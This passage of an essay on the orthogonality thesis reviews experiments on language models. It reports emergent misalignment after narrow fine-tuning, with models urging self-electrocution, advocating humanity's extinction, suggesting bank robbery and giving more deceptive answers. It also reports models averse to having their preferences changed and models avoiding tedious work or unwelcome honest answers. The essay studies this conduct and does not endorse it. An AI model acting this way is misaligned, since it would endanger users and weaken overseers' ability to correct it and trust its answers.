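Critics have complained that both papers make it easy to confuse the claim that most combinations of intelligence and goals are possible with the claim that the two are unrelated in practice. Bostrom described intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes along which agents can "freely vary", and many people take "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Armstrong wrote that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean either that few combinations are impossible or that a machine's intelligence is no guide to its probable goals, but his arguments support only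 the first reading.

Armstrong argued mainly against the view that *every* superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. His argument doesn't rule out that most of them would be kind. For example, if people built 1,000 superintelligences, 950 might be kind while the other 50 each wanted something different and useless. All 50 combinations of high intelligence and a useless goal would exist, but a superintelligence picked at random from the 1,000 would have a 95% chance of being kind.

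The criticism applies to the wording more than to what the two men believed. Armstrong said that a particular team would build the first AIs and would probably aim at a narrow range of goals. Arbital later stated that the thesis is not about what researchers will want to build, and that it is partly good news because it implies that people can build a nice AI. The older texts did not use a confusing term borrowed from statistics, but the dispute over counting possible minds shows that they could lead readers to the same mistake.

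### Narrow training that changes a model's wider conduct

Researchers can use language models to study which combinations of intelligence and goals occur in practice. These models are not superintelligent, and it is unclear whether they have final goals, so experiments on them provide only indirect evidence about the three claims.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that had security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

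Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts, counting responses that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in any subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect.

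For the independence claim, it matters whether the models stayed as able as before. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items from the subject of the fine-tuning. For each behavior, they measured how much of the room for getting worse the model had used up:

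$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *r* is the share of answers that show the behavior. A model that goes from 10% to 37% has a shift of 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. They also tested knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions, and checked whether the answers made sense.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (points) | Change in answers that made sense (points) |
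|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral's conduct and abilities both got much worse, so part of the shift in its conduct may be incompetence. Llama's conduct also got a good deal worse, but its abilities hardly changed. The clearest case is Gemma-4-31B, whose deception rose by 0.425 on this scale while its abilities held steady and its coherence barely fell. Before fine-tuning, the eight models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of these items, so Gemma's increase is roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

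These results give the possibility claim some support at present levels of ability, because models with much the same knowledge and skill can behave noticeably differently. They don't show that any goal would do equally well. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Its good conduct may be unusually robust, or the training may have missed the parts that matter, since the fine-tuning method left many of the model's unusual internal components untouched.

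The OpenAI team looked for the cause by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features. One of them responds mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The team suggests that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones. If so, different kinds of behavior in these models are linked, and training one can change others. Training a language model to write bad code also changes what it recommends to someone short of money, whereas a programmer can reverse the greenhouse program's goal without changing anything else.

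This gives some support to the default claim. Nobody trained these models to recommend robbery, and the OpenAI team found broad misalignment even when only 25% of the health answers were wrong, though with code it took 75%. But training on about 120 correct coding examples cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. That is encouraging, but only for builders who notice the problem and take care.

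The repair may be less robust than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the same model misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly.

How often the effect appears also depends heavily on the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three narrowly fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time, on 168 prompts with eight answers each. The rate is much lower in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on harmless toilet humor and found that 47 of its 1,039 coherent answers, or 4.5%, counted as misaligned. Other researchers had found 4.0% after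 training on deliberately bad code. Some of what looks like a change of values may therefore be a side effect of any unusual training. However, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on good answers to the same questions and found almost no shift.

The experiments provide little evidence about the no-correction claim. A misaligned model kept its general knowledge and went on giving bad advice, so knowledge alone did not correct it. But it had no chance to reflect at length and rewrite itself, as the young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do.

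### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Bostrom's argument that an agent protects its goal applies to agents with a clear top goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have anything like one. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which the model preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The team asked each question in both orders, then looked for scores that would reproduce the choices. If outcome *x* has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², the probability of choosing it over *y* is

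$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* scores 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples, and the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had flipped, especially their strong ones. This aversion is what Bostrom's argument predicts, and it slightly supports the no-correction claim. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and the team did not find that they resist actual changes.

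In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. For questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67. The trend was weaker when models that tended to choose options by their position were excluded, and for professional tasks it could then no longer be distinguished from chance.

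Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar applied a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They turned each of 100 outcomes from the 2025 study into a ladder of seven rungs, each better than the one below, and compared every rung with the same 30 other outcomes. A model with consistent values should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one. The smallest, middle and largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% of cases with reasoning switched on, and in 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% without it. Reasoning helped more than size did. The test is harsh because one small dip counts as a failure, and seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average. The models clearly have preferences, but these are less orderly than the 2025 results suggested.

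Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had also found mixed results in a game where scoring the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. The severity of the penalty significantly affected the model's choice in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario.

Even a consistent preference may not be a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) ranked outcomes by seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition in which the winner's sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each text was written for preferred the one for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better text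 76.8% of the time. The models wrote worse when the prize was something generally harmful than when there was no prize, so some values did affect their work. But the rankings seemed to reflect how the models answer questions more than what they were trying to bring about.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies the same question by examining models' mistakes. It distinguishes systematic bias, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, from erratic error, where its wrong answers vary. In a simplified environment, erratic errors came to dominate as models grew. If that also holds for more capable systems, many failures will resemble industrial accidents, and a carelessly built AI may have no stable goal. That would count against the picture of an AI single-mindedly making paperclips, though such accidents could still be dangerous.

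### Whether more capable models want the same things

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew. This would be surprising if intelligence and values were unrelated among existing models. The team attributes it to large models learning from much the same text. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that models agreed strongly about which questions to answer (a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models) and less about professional tasks (around 0.5 to 0.6).

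Developers also aim for similar conduct, and some now publish how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A correlation between ability and values among models with such similar training does not refute the possibility claim, because nobody has tried equally hard to build a highly capable model with very different values. The correlation also does not show that intelligence corrects bad goals. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, for example, but their training could explain that.

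The models shared some preferences that their developers didn't want. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In 2026, models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences appeared despite efforts to train the models well, so they are slight evidence for the default claim, though none resembles a wish to harm humanity.

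*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together from human writing and select answers that are likely to be both correct and good. But learning two things together doesn't make them inseparable, and the fine-tuning experiments changed the values the models expressed while mostly preserving their knowledge. The argument is stronger against the default claim. If human writing gives a model decent values along with its knowledge, its builders start much closer to a good result than Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected, provided that later training doesn't undo those values.
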